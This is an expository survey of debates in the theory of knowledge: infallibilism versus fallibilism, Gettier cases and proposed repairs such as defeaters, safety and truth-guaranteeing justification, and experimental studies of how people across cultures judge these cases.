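Williamson's account of evidence has trouble explaining how the walker should bet. If she should match her credence to her evidence, then when the ranger is right she should have credence 1 and accept any bet on the water, however bad the odds. If she should refuse some of these bets, the reason must be something other than how strongly her evidence supports there being water. The natural explanation is that she can't be sure that she knows. But then she should bet as if the probability were about 0.98, the value it would have if her evidence were only that the ranger said so.

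### Brown's defence of fallibilism

Jessica Brown's *Fallibilism* is largely a reply to infallibilists like Williamson. She objects that if everything a person knows is evidence, then the fact that there is water should be evidence for itself. But if a walker's friends ask what evidence she has that there is water, she can't answer "There is water". Kelp, Carter and Simion (2022) reply that fallibilists have this problem too. A fallibilist might say that a person's evidence includes whatever she justifiably believes. But the walker justifiably believes whatever she knows, so the fact that there is water would still be part of her evidence.

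Brown's second objection is that the walker seems equally justified whether or not the ranger is right, although her evidence is stronger when he is. Kelp, Carter and Simion offer two answers. She may be only blameless when the ranger is wrong, and people may mistake this for being justified. Or an infallibilist might explain justified belief in terms of knowledge without equating the two, so she could be justified in both cases. The second answer fits JTB better, because the definition needs a separate truth condition only if some justified beliefs are false.

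They also argue that infallibilists can explain how deduction extends knowledge. If knowledge tolerates a small risk of error, someone can know P and know Q while "P and Q" is too risky to know. Brown replies that deduction can fail to extend knowledge on any theory. Suppose a woman correctly deduces a conclusion, and then a reliable informant wrongly persuades her that she has taken a drug that impairs her reasoning. She no longer knows the conclusion, but she may still know the premises. Kelp, Carter and Simion answer that deduction extends knowledge except when there is a defeater like this one.

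The exception solves the drug case but not the historian's. If she knows each of her 100 claims, then on Williamson's account each has probability 1 on her evidence, and so does the claim that they are all true. Few people would accept that she can know that her book has no mistakes just by putting the claims together. So an infallibilist who wants to keep the principle has to accept that she can, or deny that she knows every one of the claims.

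The last dispute concerns a puzzle that Lewis credits to Saul Kripke. If a woman knows there is water, any evidence against it is misleading, so it seems that she may disregard it. The usual answer is that strong new evidence destroys her knowledge. But weak evidence, such as a small child's report that the gorge looked dry, might not. Brown thinks she can then keep her knowledge while becoming slightly less confident. Kelp, Carter and Simion object that it sounds absurd to say "This evidence is misleading, but I should be less confident because of it."

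It does sound absurd, but Brown's advice is sensible. A woman who lowers her credence from 0.995 to 0.99 after hearing the child is responding reasonably, and it would be strange if knowing there was water entitled her to ignore what she heard.

### Infallible belief and twenty coins

Dutant is also an infallibilist, but he defines infallibility by comparing beliefs. A belief's "peers" are the beliefs that resemble it in the ways that matter for knowledge, and a belief is infallible if it has no false peers. Suppose a man looks at a pen and correctly judges that it is less than two inches long. If the pen had been a tenth of an inch longer, he would have made the same judgment and been wrong. That false belief is a peer of his actual one, so he doesn't know that the pen is less than two inches long.

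This need not lead to scepticism. A demon could give someone experiences just like those of a person looking at a real gorge. Dutant thinks earlier infallibilists such as Descartes wrongly assumed that beliefs which are alike from the inside are always peers. The beliefs of the demon's victim have very different causes and are formed in very different circumstances, so her mistakes don't threaten anyone else's knowledge.

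Chance is more of a problem. Suppose someone is about to toss 20 fair coins, and a woman believes that they will not all land heads. The chance that she is wrong is 1 in 1,048,576. Dutant thinks she can know that they won't all land heads, although she couldn't know that a ticket in a lottery with that many tickets would lose. If no number of coins were enough for her to know this, people would know very little, since even the mixing of milk into tea depends on a vast number of chance collisions. His explanation is that a typical mixture of heads and tails is more normal than 20 heads. When the coins land in a typical mixture, the false belief she would have had if they had all landed heads is not a peer of her belief. In a lottery, no ticket's winning is more normal than another's.

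Dutant uses judgements about who knows what to work out which beliefs are peers, rather than defining peers independently of knowledge, and says that his theory would fail if the resulting pattern turned out to be arbitrary. The coin example gives some support to his use of normality, because mathematicians have an independent notion of a random sequence. But it also shows how little his infallibilism excludes, since the woman's belief counts as infallible despite a known chance of error, and many fallibilists could agree that she knows. They would be less likely to accept his further claim that people should be certain of whatever they know, which he leaves to defend another time.

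### Paying the sceptical price

Climenhaga defends infallibilism, a much stricter view on which people know only what is certain for them. For the sake of argument, he grants the critics that people would then know only facts about their own minds and truths they can grasp immediately by intuition. He counts this against infallibilism, but thinks the view explains enough else to outweigh it.

He argues that if someone knows P, she can act as if P is true. Suppose knowledge required only a probability of 0.9, and a woman knows P with exactly that probability. She is offered a bet that wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Its expected value is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $10 = −$0.10, so she should refuse it, although she supposedly knows that she would win. Raising the required probability doesn't help if it stays short of 1, because we can always increase the loss. He makes the same kind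 of argument from the premise that someone who knows P should be able to stop investigating it. He also uses the preface paradox to argue that, if knowledge required less than probability 1, an author who knew each claim in her book could not come to know by deduction that all of them are true.

Climenhaga (2023) explains in *How Infallibilists Can Have It All* that certainty in this sense is more than probability 1. For example, 7,921 is not prime, because it is 89 × 89. This is a truth of arithmetic, so its probability is 1 on anyone's evidence. But someone who believes it only because she will win a prize if it is true is not in a position to be certain of it. Climenhaga proposes that knowledge is a basic state of mind that makes a proposition certain for the person who is in it. In this later paper he leaves open whether perception can give people this kind of knowledge of the outside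 world.

If knowledge requires certainty and nobody can be certain about the outside world, the theory undermines some of its own support. Climenhaga quotes statisticians and philosophers who treat background knowledge as evidence, and infers that whatever people know is part of their evidence. But this background knowledge normally includes facts about the outside world, such as which factory a sample came from, and on the sceptical version nobody knows these. Similarly, people associate knowledge with the end of inquiry because they stop inquiring once they know things like whether a shop is open. Climenhaga suggests that people speak loosely when they claim such knowledge, or wrongly think that their ordinary beliefs are certain. Even if he is right, we would still need to distinguish someone who has looked up the opening hours from someone who is guessing, and justified true belief might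 describe that difference well.

### What the sceptic's knowledge would be like

Jonathan Kvanvig's *Skepticism and Fallibilism* (2025) asks what people would have to be like to have the kind of knowledge that sceptics deny them. Salow (2026), in a review also titled *Skepticism and Fallibilism*, takes Kvanvig's answer to be total control. A person knows something, in the sceptic's sense, when the abilities she used to form her belief completely explain why it is true, with no help from luck or the environment. Kvanvig does not claim that this is the only acceptable conception, and he also develops a non-sceptical one, on which knowledge is a state suitably close to the sceptic's ideal.

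Kvanvig thinks the ideal can tell us about human knowledge only if it is an improved version of abilities people already have. Perfect eyesight and perfect deduction are fairly easy to imagine. Perfect inductive reasoning is harder to imagine, because inductive conclusions go beyond the evidence and new evidence can overturn them. He imagines a reasoning machine that draws every conclusion its information supports, and proposes that people should use inductive reasoning only when it would lead the machine to a conclusion on every question. He also assumes that "truth leaves tracks", meaning that there is evidence to be found for every truth, and argues that inductive reasoning used this way would then never lead to error.

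Salow replies with a world that contains only 100 black ravens and one white one. An observer has seen the black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black, including the one she hasn't seen. All her observations were accurate, and she has an answer to every question about her world, but she is wrong about the last raven. The truth does leave evidence, and she may find the white raven tomorrow, but her view is already complete and mistaken. Kvanvig seems to have assumed that if evidence exists, the reasoner already has it.

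The only repair Salow sees for the argument is to restrict inductive reasoning to reasoners who have all possible evidence. That would take the ideal too far from anything people do. Someone who had examined all 101 ravens would not need to infer the colour of the last one. The example also makes it harder to define knowledge as a state close to the ideal. The observer who has seen 100 of the 101 ravens has come very close to examining them all, but her belief is still false, so the definition would also have to require truth.

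## What do Gettier cases show, and can a better definition avoid them?

Anyone who thinks people can know things on fallible evidence has to deal with the two cases Gettier published in 1963. In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get it, and he too is carrying ten coins, though he is unaware of both facts. Smith has good reason for his belief, and it is true, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket rather than the ones he counted.

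In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He remembers Jones always owning one, and Jones has just offered him a lift in a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks three places at random, Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk, and for each one forms the belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is there. An "either … or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true, so all three beliefs follow from Jones's owning a Ford. But Jones doesn't own a Ford. He is driving a rented car, and by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief about Barcelona is therefore true, and it is justified because he deduced it from something he was justified in believing. Gettier concluded that JTB is false, since in both cases Smith meets its three conditions without knowing. He didn't propose a replacement.

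Gettier's argument depends on his two assumptions about justification, one of which is fallibilism, the view that a justified belief can be false. If only evidence that guaranteed the truth could justify a belief, Smith would not have been justified in believing that Jones would get the job or that Jones owned a Ford, and neither case would work. So the problem arises because philosophers gave up certainty as a condition of justification. Requiring a feeling of certainty would not solve it. Ayer's definition required a person to be sure, but Smith can be completely sure that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona and still not know it.

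The other assumption is that deduction passes justification on to its conclusion. Smith deduces each conclusion from a single proposition, so he adds no risk of error. Rejecting this assumption would not help much, because similar cases need no deduction. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. In Roderick Chisholm's case, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, someone looks into a field and sees a dog disguised as a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of sight behind a hill. The Indian philosopher Śrīharṣa constructed such examples in the 1100s, long before Gettier's paper, as Turri notes in *Manifest Failure*.

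### Bad luck cancelled by good luck

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gives a recipe for producing these cases. Mary has good but not perfect eyesight. From 15 feet away, in a dim living room, she sees a man in her husband's usual chair and believes that her husband is in the room. She has done this many times and has almost always been right. But today the man is her husband's brother, and she has strong reason to think the brother is in Australia. Her belief is false, although she was as careful as usual. Now suppose her husband is also in the room, sitting where she can't see him. Mary's belief is now true and her grounds for it are the same, but she doesn't know that he is there.

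Zagzebski argues that the recipe works against any definition on which knowledge is true belief plus some further condition, so long as that condition doesn't guarantee truth. The condition might be good evidence, a reliable process or properly working faculties. Her argument goes like this:

1. If the condition doesn't guarantee truth, a false belief can meet it as fully as knowledge requires.
2. We can change the story by adding a fact that makes the belief true but has nothing to do with why it meets the condition.
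3. The belief is then true and still meets the condition, so the definition implies that it is knowledge.
4. But it is true only by luck, so it is not knowledge.

The original error must also be due to luck. If some describable feature of the situation always caused such errors, a philosopher could add the absence of that feature to the definition, and the condition would then guarantee truth.

If Zagzebski is right, better evidence can't solve the problem. A brighter room would make Mary less likely to make her mistake. But as long as she could still make it, her husband could happen to be sitting on the other side of the room, and her belief would be true by luck.

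### Requiring true premises

Smith reasoned from a false belief both times, so the natural repair is to say, as Gilbert Harman proposed, that nobody gains knowledge by reasoning from a false belief. This also explains why Mary lacks knowledge, if she reasoned from the false belief that the man in the chair was her husband.

Richard Feldman pointed out in 1974 that Smith could reach his conclusion about the coins without ever forming the false belief that Jones will get the job. He could reason only from the fact that the president told him Jones would get it. This premise is true and supports the conclusion equally well, but Smith still wouldn't know that the conclusion is true. The walker whose gorge refilled from a burst main also reasoned only from true premises.

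Turri thinks Harman could answer by extending the rule to false assumptions, since Smith takes it for granted that the president is right. He thinks it is a more serious problem that the rule excludes some cases of knowledge. In a case he adapts from Ted Warfield, Hans brings 100 copies of a handout to a talk, counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that he has enough. There are only 52, because one man changed seats and Hans counted him twice. Hans reasoned from a false belief, but he surely knows that he has enough copies.

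Keith Lehrer suggested a milder rule that forbids only falsehoods the person couldn't give up without seriously weakening her evidence. Hans might satisfy this rule, since he could rely instead on the belief that there are about 50 people in the room. But the rule depends on how much weakening counts as serious, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that epistemologists have not settled this.

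### Requiring that there be no defeaters

If Smith learned that Jones's car was rented, he would no longer be justified in believing that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, so the fact about the car is a defeater. In the 1960s and 1970s many philosophers proposed that knowledge is justified true belief with no defeaters, not even ones the person never learns of.

Taken literally, this is very strict. Suppose a walker sees water in the gorge while a normally truthful ranger, confusing it with another gorge, tells someone it's dry. If she heard about his report but not about his mistake, she might reasonably doubt her eyes. It is hard to believe that a remark she never hears could stop her knowing what she sees. The strict version also makes the truth condition unnecessary. If a belief is false, that fact is itself a defeater, so only true beliefs could pass.

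Zagzebski uses a medical case against weaker versions. Dr Jones has a patient with all the symptoms of virus X, and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies to it. No other known virus causes these symptoms. All her evidence is true, and no evidence she has access to counts significantly against her diagnosis of virus X. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection because of the patient's unusual biochemistry. Her diagnosis is justified but false. Now suppose the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibodies. Her belief that he has virus X is now true, but his new infection has nothing to do with her evidence, so she doesn't know that he has it.

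Zagzebski says that no false belief plays a part in this case. She may be wrong, because Dr Jones presumably also believes that virus X is causing the symptoms. But Dr Jones needn't have inferred her diagnosis from that belief, since the symptoms and the blood test support the diagnosis directly. One could also insist that the unknown virus is a defeater, because any doctor who learned of it would withdraw the diagnosis. This brings back the strict version, under which facts that nobody could have been expected to discover can prevent knowledge.

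### Safety and the fake barns

Other philosophers require that a belief be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. On Duncan Pritchard's version, quoted in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, people know a contingent proposition only if it is true in most of the nearby possible situations where they believe it. The man with the stopped clock fails this test, because he would have been wrong if he had looked a few minutes later. So does Mary, if her husband could easily have been in the kitchen.

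The word "most" makes the condition too weak. A man who believes that his lottery ticket lost is right in 999 of 1,000 equally close possibilities, so his belief is safe, although he doesn't know that it lost. Requiring truth in *all* the nearby possibilities would exclude him. But the actual situation is itself one of those possibilities, so the stricter condition would guarantee truth as well.

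Turri describes a belief that is true by luck but could not easily have been false. Watson is investigating a murder scene competently but not brilliantly, and Sherlock Holmes sees that he is about to conclude, wrongly, that the murderer has a limp. Holmes doesn't want Watson to be discouraged, so he finds the real murderer and kicks him hard enough to give him a permanent limp. Watson's belief is now true, and it could not easily have been false, because Holmes was determined to make it true. But Watson doesn't know that the murderer has a limp. Turri directs the case at Ernest Sosa's proposal that knowledge is belief that is true because it is competent, but it is just as much a problem for safety. Pritchard later added that the person must reach the truth through reliable abilities. But Watson did use his abilities, and Holmes helped him only because he was using them so well.

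The best-known application of safety is to a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry is driving through a region where, unknown to him, the inhabitants have put up many façades that look just like real barns from the road. In Zagzebski's version there are three for every real barn. Henry happens to look at a real barn and believes it is a barn. He could easily have looked at a façade instead, so his belief isn't safe. Most epistemologists deny that he knows it is a barn, though some doubt that this is a proper Gettier case.

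There is good reason for the doubt. Mary's belief is true because of a man she can't see, and Dr Jones's belief is true because of an infection that hasn't affected any of her evidence. Henry, by contrast, is looking with normal eyesight at the very barn his belief is about. It's also hard to say how many façades would deprive him of knowledge, or how near they would have to be. Someone who thinks Henry knows can reasonably treat the case as evidence against safety.

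| Belief | Does the person reason from a falsehood? | Could it easily have been false? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona | Yes | Yes | Not knowledge |
| Dr Jones: the patient has virus X | No | Yes | Not knowledge |
| Henry: that is a barn | No | Yes | Not knowledge, but disputed |
| Watson: the murderer has a limp | Yes | No | Not knowledge |
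| Hans: there are enough handouts | Yes | No | Knowledge |

If Watson infers that the murderer has a limp from the belief that the murderer already had one at the time of the crime, he reasons from a falsehood. Hans and Watson then have the same answers to both questions, but only Hans has knowledge. So no combination of these two conditions can account for all the verdicts. The difference is that Hans was right because his count, though slightly wrong, was close enough, while Watson was right because a kick later gave the murderer a limp.

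### Justification that guarantees truth

Zagzebski's argument leaves defenders of definitions like JTB with a dilemma. If justification doesn't guarantee truth, some justified beliefs will be true only by luck. If it does, Gettier cases disappear, but the separate truth condition is redundant. *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit, 2003) shows that many philosophers chose a guarantee of truth because of Gettier. For example, Goldman's 1967 theory required the fact to help cause the belief in an appropriate way, and a fact that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Robert Nozick required that the person would not have believed the proposition if it had been false.

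This kind of guarantee comes from the connection between a belief and the fact it is about, and doesn't require evidence that rules out error. When a woman sees water in a gorge, the water helps to cause her belief, so Goldman's condition can be met even though her experience might have been a hallucination and she may be unable to prove that the connection exists. Choosing this side of the dilemma therefore needn't lead to scepticism, though demanding infallible evidence would.

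Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, express the idea in a formal logic. One of their axioms is that a claim is true if there is an adequate reason to believe it. Smith's reason supports the false claim that Jones owns a Ford, so it cannot be adequate, even though he believes that it is. JTB therefore fails if "justified" means having a reason that one takes to be adequate, but it may be correct if "justified" means having a reason that *is* adequate. Egré and colleagues deliberately leave "adequate" undefined, and admit that it may mean something like "good enough for knowledge", which would make the definition circular.

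Turri explains more clearly what goes wrong in Gettier cases. A glass that a baby knocks off a table breaks because it is fragile. If someone rushes to catch a falling carafe because it is fragile, its fragility helps to explain why it stays in one piece, but only breaking manifests fragility. Similarly, Watson's competence helps to explain why he ended up with a true belief, but his being right doesn't manifest that competence. This account also seems to give the right result for Mary, and for Hans if we count a slightly inaccurate head count as competent. But a definition along these lines also guarantees truth, because a false belief can't be a case of being right. It also moves some distance from the idea that a person's justification depends on how good her reasons are.

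Trenton Merricks argues that "warrant", his term for whatever turns true belief into knowledge, must guarantee truth. Suppose Smith has a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort. Now suppose instead that, seconds before Smith formed the belief, an aunt of Jones's died thousands of miles away and left him an Escort. Smith's belief would then be true by accident. The death of a woman unknown to Smith could hardly have removed the belief's warrant, so it would be both warranted and accidentally true. But that is impossible, because a warranted true belief is knowledge, and knowledge can't be true by accident. Merricks concludes that no false belief can be warranted.

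Howard-Snyder and colleagues reply that the aunt's death could make a difference. They propose that a belief is warranted only if, were it true, it would not be true by accident. Some false beliefs meet this condition. In their example, visitors to a zoo see what looks like a zebra, but it is a mule that the keeper painted after accidentally poisoning the real zebra last night. If the visitors' belief that there was a zebra there had been true, that would probably have been because the keeper had not poisoned the zebra, and they would have been looking at it in the normal way. If we follow Zagzebski's recipe and put another zebra behind a shed in the enclosure, the belief becomes true, but only by accident, so it no longer meets the condition.

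This exposes a gap in the recipe, which assumes that the lucky fact leaves the belief's warrant unchanged. A condition can exclude lucky beliefs without guaranteeing truth if it also depends on facts like the presence of the second zebra. But this does little to help JTB, because a zebra that the visitors can't see, and that has no effect on them, doesn't change how good their reasons are. It is odd to say that it makes them less justified. Zagzebski also objected that the condition is vague and ad hoc. Howard-Snyder and colleagues answer that they meant it as a test for theories of warrant, not as a definition of knowledge. That is fair, but a complete definition would still have to explain what makes a belief accidentally true.

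### Is Smith justified or only excused?

Williamson takes the idea of guaranteed truth further and holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. This rules out Gettier cases, because Smith's belief isn't knowledge and so isn't fully justified. He has only an excuse for it, like a careful surgeon who kills a patient because a lab technician switched the labels on two bottles.

Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, ask what excuses the surgeon. Williamson suggests that people have an excuse for a false belief when they mistakenly think it is knowledge, so the surgeon's excuse would presumably be that he mistakenly thought he was doing the right thing. But a careless surgeon who grabs the nearest bottle without reading the label also thinks so, and we don't excuse him. We excuse the first surgeon because his mistake was rational. Explaining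 the excuse therefore requires a kind of justification that is more than blamelessness and less than knowledge. Smith has this kind of justification, and it is enough to set up Gettier's cases.

They add that success doesn't make an attempt better justified. If two people shoot at a terrorist who is about to blow up a school and only one hits him, both were equally justified in shooting. If believing is an attempt to know, as Williamson suggests, someone who rationally tries to know and fails can be as justified as someone who succeeds.

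This reply is convincing about JTB. Williamson can use "justified" as he likes, but if it applies only to knowledge, then "knowledge is justified true belief" is true but does not help explain what knowledge is. He must also say that two people who respond equally well to equally good evidence can differ in justification because one of them was unlucky.

### Does Smith know after all?

The dilemma also disappears if people in Gettier cases have knowledge. In *Non-Pickwickian Belief and ‘The Gettier Problem’*, Biro (2017) defends JTB partly by doubting that a rational person would form Smith's belief the way he does. This has some force against the Barcelona case, since people rarely combine a belief about a car with a claim about a random city. But Mary's belief is ordinary. Biro also answers that in some of the later cases it isn't clear that the person lacks knowledge.

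The philosopher Stephen Hetherington once defended the view that Smith does know, but by luck. On this view, Smith nearly had a false belief, and so nearly failed to know, but he still has knowledge, though of poor quality. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that a person can learn the time from a stopped clock by looking at the right moment. Most epistemologists find this too odd to accept, although it would take surveys to find out whether other people do too.

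In *The Gettier-illusion* (2012), Hetherington accuses those who deny that Smith knows of "unwittingly being infallibilists". They usually say Smith doesn't know because he could easily have been wrong. But the belief in a Gettier case is true by definition. Hetherington infers that the belief, considered *as* one in a Gettier case, cannot be false, so a possible situation in which Smith is wrong has no bearing on what is special about the case. If so, the only complaint left against Smith's evidence is that it was fallible, and a fallibilist can't object to that.

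The argument seems to confuse two claims. The winner of a race necessarily finished first, but it does not follow that the woman who won could not have lost. Hetherington replies that we are trying to explain what it is to be in a Gettier case, so we have to consider the belief under that description. A *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his 2016 book, *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, suggests a way round this, which is to consider only situations in which the belief is true and ask what they have in common. The answer may be that each is close to a situation in which the belief is false. The reviewer admits to asserting this without argument, and Watson's belief looks like an exception.

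A better answer to Hetherington is that Mary's evidence is just as fallible on an ordinary evening as when her brother-in-law is in the chair. Fallibilists say she knows only on the ordinary evening. If fallibility were their reason for denying her knowledge, they would have to deny it on both evenings. The difference is that on the ordinary evening her belief that her husband is in the room comes from seeing him there.

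Norton, who quotes Hetherington's charge with approval, finds signs of infallibilism in Peter Unger's 1968 proposal that people know something when it is not at all accidental that they are right. Unger imagined a shuffled pack with a billion white cards and one of another colour, and hesitated to say that a man could know the top card was white before seeing it. But this hesitation is compatible with fallibilism. Many fallibilists hesitate to say that people can know a lottery ticket will lose, yet still allow that people can learn things from a friend's phone call, which is less reliable than the odds against winning.

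By 2016 Hetherington had changed his position. He now accepts that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge, and argues that their evidence isn't good enough because it leaves out some fact about their situation. Knowledge could then still be justified true belief, with a stricter standard for justification. But nobody is aware of every fact about her situation, so he needs to say which ones matter, and according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he gives no way to tell. Philosophers who add a no-defeaters condition to the definition have much the same problem.

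### Are the cases harmless?

Norton thinks nobody needs to solve the Gettier problem. If knowledge is simply well-supported belief, with no truth condition, Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and it doesn't matter that his belief is true by luck. Norton regards Gettier cases as less worrying than ordinary errors, because someone who trusts a stopped clock may miss a train if it shows the wrong time but comes to no harm if it happens to be right. He also argues that no condition added to JTB can make inductive evidence infallible. Such conditions could at most pick out the true beliefs that deserve to be called knowledge, and he takes more than 60 years of disagreement as a sign that no simple rule will do even that.

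Norton may be right about simple rules, and a definition of knowledge can't improve anyone's evidence. But he has to accept that Smith would know that Jones owned a Ford when Jones didn't, and that a man could know from a stopped clock that it was noon when it was actually eleven. He also underestimates the harm that a lucky true belief can do. A man who looks at the stopped clock when it really is noon will probably trust it again an hour later, when it still shows noon. Dr Jones is right that her patient has virus X, but if she treats him only for that, she won't treat the virus that is making him ill.

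## Do people outside philosophy agree about Gettier cases?

Smith's belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona is a counterexample to JTB only if he doesn't know it. Most philosophers find it obvious that he doesn't. But they are a small group, and many learned the case from teachers who had already accepted this judgment. Since 2001, philosophers and psychologists have tested whether other people agree, usually by giving them short stories and asking what the characters know.

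### Does the verdict depend on culture?

Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich began this work in "Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions" (2001). They told students at Rutgers University about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so he thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't realize that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. Of 66 students with a Western background, 17 (26 per cent) chose "really knows", compared with 13 of 23 with an East Asian background (57 per cent) and 14 of 23 with a background in the Indian subcontinent (61 per cent).

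If these figures were typical, philosophers would have rejected a definition of knowledge because of a judgement that many competent English speakers don't share. But the groups were small, and Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Registered Replication Report* that the study also had no control stories and that later cross-cultural studies, including one by Hamid Seyedsayamdost in 2015, did not find the difference.

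Stich himself took part in two of the later studies. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Machery, Stich and colleagues found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all judge some justified true beliefs not to be knowledge. They suggested that this might be part of how all humans think about knowledge. They later thought this conclusion might have been premature, because all four countries are large industrial societies and some participants were students.

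For *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), Machery, Stich and a larger team recruited 2,838 people at 24 sites, who spoke 17 languages. In their story, Paul Jones's wife Mary is hours late home from work. He calls a hospital and learns that it admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. The team asked participants whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. A second question let them answer that he "thought he knew" but didn't, because people sometimes say "know" when they only mean "feel sure".

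The team analysed the answers of 2,230 people, leaving out those who thought Paul's belief was unjustified, because they could deny that he knew without disagreeing with JTB. On the first question, people at more than a dozen sites were clearly more likely than the French participants to deny that Paul knew. The odds of a denial were about 4.5 times as high in Brazil as in France, so if half of a French group said Paul didn't know, about 82 per cent of an otherwise similar Brazilian group would. Men and women gave the same answers. The odds of a denial were twice as high among people who got full marks on a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers as among those who scored zero, so the denials don't seem to come from careless reading.

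These differences are hard to interpret because the participants didn't read a version in which Paul had found the right Mary Jones. Brazilians may give more weight than the French to the lucky coincidence, or they may just be more reluctant to say that anybody knows anything. To find out which, researchers need to compare versions of the story that differ only in the luck.

### Different kinds of luck

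In a story by Starmans and Friedman (2012), Katie leaves her pen on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the pen, but his partner absent-mindedly leaves an identical one in its place. Katie's belief that there is a pen on the table is still true, but only because of the second pen. Starmans and Friedman found that people were about as willing to attribute knowledge in a case like this as in an ordinary one. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues argued instead in 2013 that people outside philosophy do deny knowledge to characters in Gettier cases.

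Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, suspected that researchers were getting different results because they were testing different kinds of luck. They first tested 135 Americans with a story about Darrel, an ecologist who sees what looks like a red speckled ground squirrel through his binoculars. In one version, it is a squirrel and nothing threatens his judgement, and 81 per cent of readers said he "knows" there is such a squirrel in the area rather than "only believes" it. In another, similar-looking prairie dogs have invaded the park, but Darrel happens to be looking at a squirrel, and 67 per cent said he knows. When the animal was a prairie dog, only 16 per cent said he knows.

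A later experiment, with 813 participants, separated the kinds of luck more thoroughly. Participants read about Emma, who buys a stone from a shop's diamond display, puts it in her pocket and leaves. They then judged whether she knows, as she leaves, that there is a diamond in her pocket.

| What happens | Said that Emma knows |
|---|---|
| She buys a diamond | 90% |
| She buys a diamond, and a thief tries to steal it but fails | 83% |
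| She buys a diamond, a thief steals it, and someone slips a diamond into her pocket | 55% |
| She buys a diamond and a thief steals it, but her grandmother once sewed another into the pocket | 39% |
| She buys a fake, a thief steals it, and someone slips a diamond into her pocket | 38% |
| She buys a fake and a thief steals it, but her grandmother once sewed a diamond into the pocket | 19% |
| She buys a fake | 12% |

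Emma's belief is true in every version except the last, and the researchers excluded participants who didn't think it was reasonable. If a reasonable belief is justified, JTB implies that she knows in the first six versions. Yet when she bought a fake and was right only because of her grandmother's diamond, people were almost as reluctant to say that she knew as when she was wrong. This is the version most like Gettier's Barcelona case, in which Smith is wrong about the Ford but right because of something unrelated to it. The 83 per cent who attributed knowledge when the theft failed don't help a defender of JTB, because a definition has to fit all the cases.

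Turri and colleagues conclude that "Gettier case" is a useless category for psychologists, since by some philosophers' criteria it covers both the version with 83 per cent and the one with 19 per cent. They are right that the label doesn't predict how people will answer, and even the finer distinctions don't predict it very precisely. In one experiment, the squirrel Darrel saw leaves and another arrives, and 66 per cent of participants said he knew there was a squirrel there. When a new, larger group read almost the same story, only 54 per cent said so.

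The last row also matters for Norton's proposal to drop the truth condition. Emma had good reason to think she had bought a diamond, but hardly anyone said she knew it. Turri and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible, but the simplest is that people treat knowledge as factive, meaning that nobody can know something false.

### A larger test of the counterfeit cases

The difference between 81 and 67 per cent in the first squirrel experiment was not statistically significant, and the paper reporting it concluded that a failed threat makes no significant difference to whether people attribute knowledge. Hall and colleagues tested this on more than 4,700 adults in 19 countries and regions, with student teams collecting the data. They used the story about Darrel, a story about Gerald based on the fake barns, and a story in which Emma picks out the only real diamond among fakes.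 Each participant read all three stories, one in an ordinary version, one in which the character is right by luck, and one in which the character is wrong.

| Said that the character knows | Ordinary | Right by luck | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel and the squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald and the barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma and the diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three stories | 57% | 43% | 18% |

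Hall and colleagues found that the odds of someone attributing knowledge were 1.86 times as high in the ordinary versions as in the lucky ones. In the original experiment they were about twice as high, but it had so few participants that the true figure could have been anywhere between 0.77 and 5.21. Hall and colleagues had enough participants to show that the effect wasn't chance. The effect is modest, as one might expect for a kind of case that philosophers also disagree about. We can infer little from it about the Barcelona case or the case of Mary and her brother-in-law, where the character misidentifies what is in front of her.

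The results for the ordinary versions are at least as much of a problem for JTB. When Emma picked a real diamond and there were no fakes to fool her, 94 per cent of participants called her belief reasonable, but only 35 per cent said that she knew. Every version of her story mentions that she can't tell a diamond from a fake, whereas Darrel is an expert. People may therefore require better evidence for knowledge than for reasonable belief. A defender of JTB can accept this by saying that "justified" means more than "reasonable", but then can't use the high reasonableness ratings to show that the characters' beliefs were justified.

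Most participants answered on a scale from 0 ("believes") to 100 ("knows"), and most chose a point near one end or the other. They seem to treat knowing as all or nothing even when they can say that someone partly knows. One reason for caution about the data is that Hall and colleagues excluded nearly half of the people who completed the survey, mostly for failing to answer all three comprehension questions correctly.

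### Remembering "thought" as "knew"

Asking people to choose between "knows" and "only believes" may make them more suspicious of a character. Powell, Horne, Pinillos and Holyoak (2015) avoided asking. They had participants read a story in which a character "thought" something, and later asked them to recall the word. People tend to remember the meaning of a passage better than its wording, so if readers took the character to have knowledge, some should wrongly remember the word as "knew". The researchers counted how often participants recalled "knew" or a near synonym, and compared the results across different versions of the stories.

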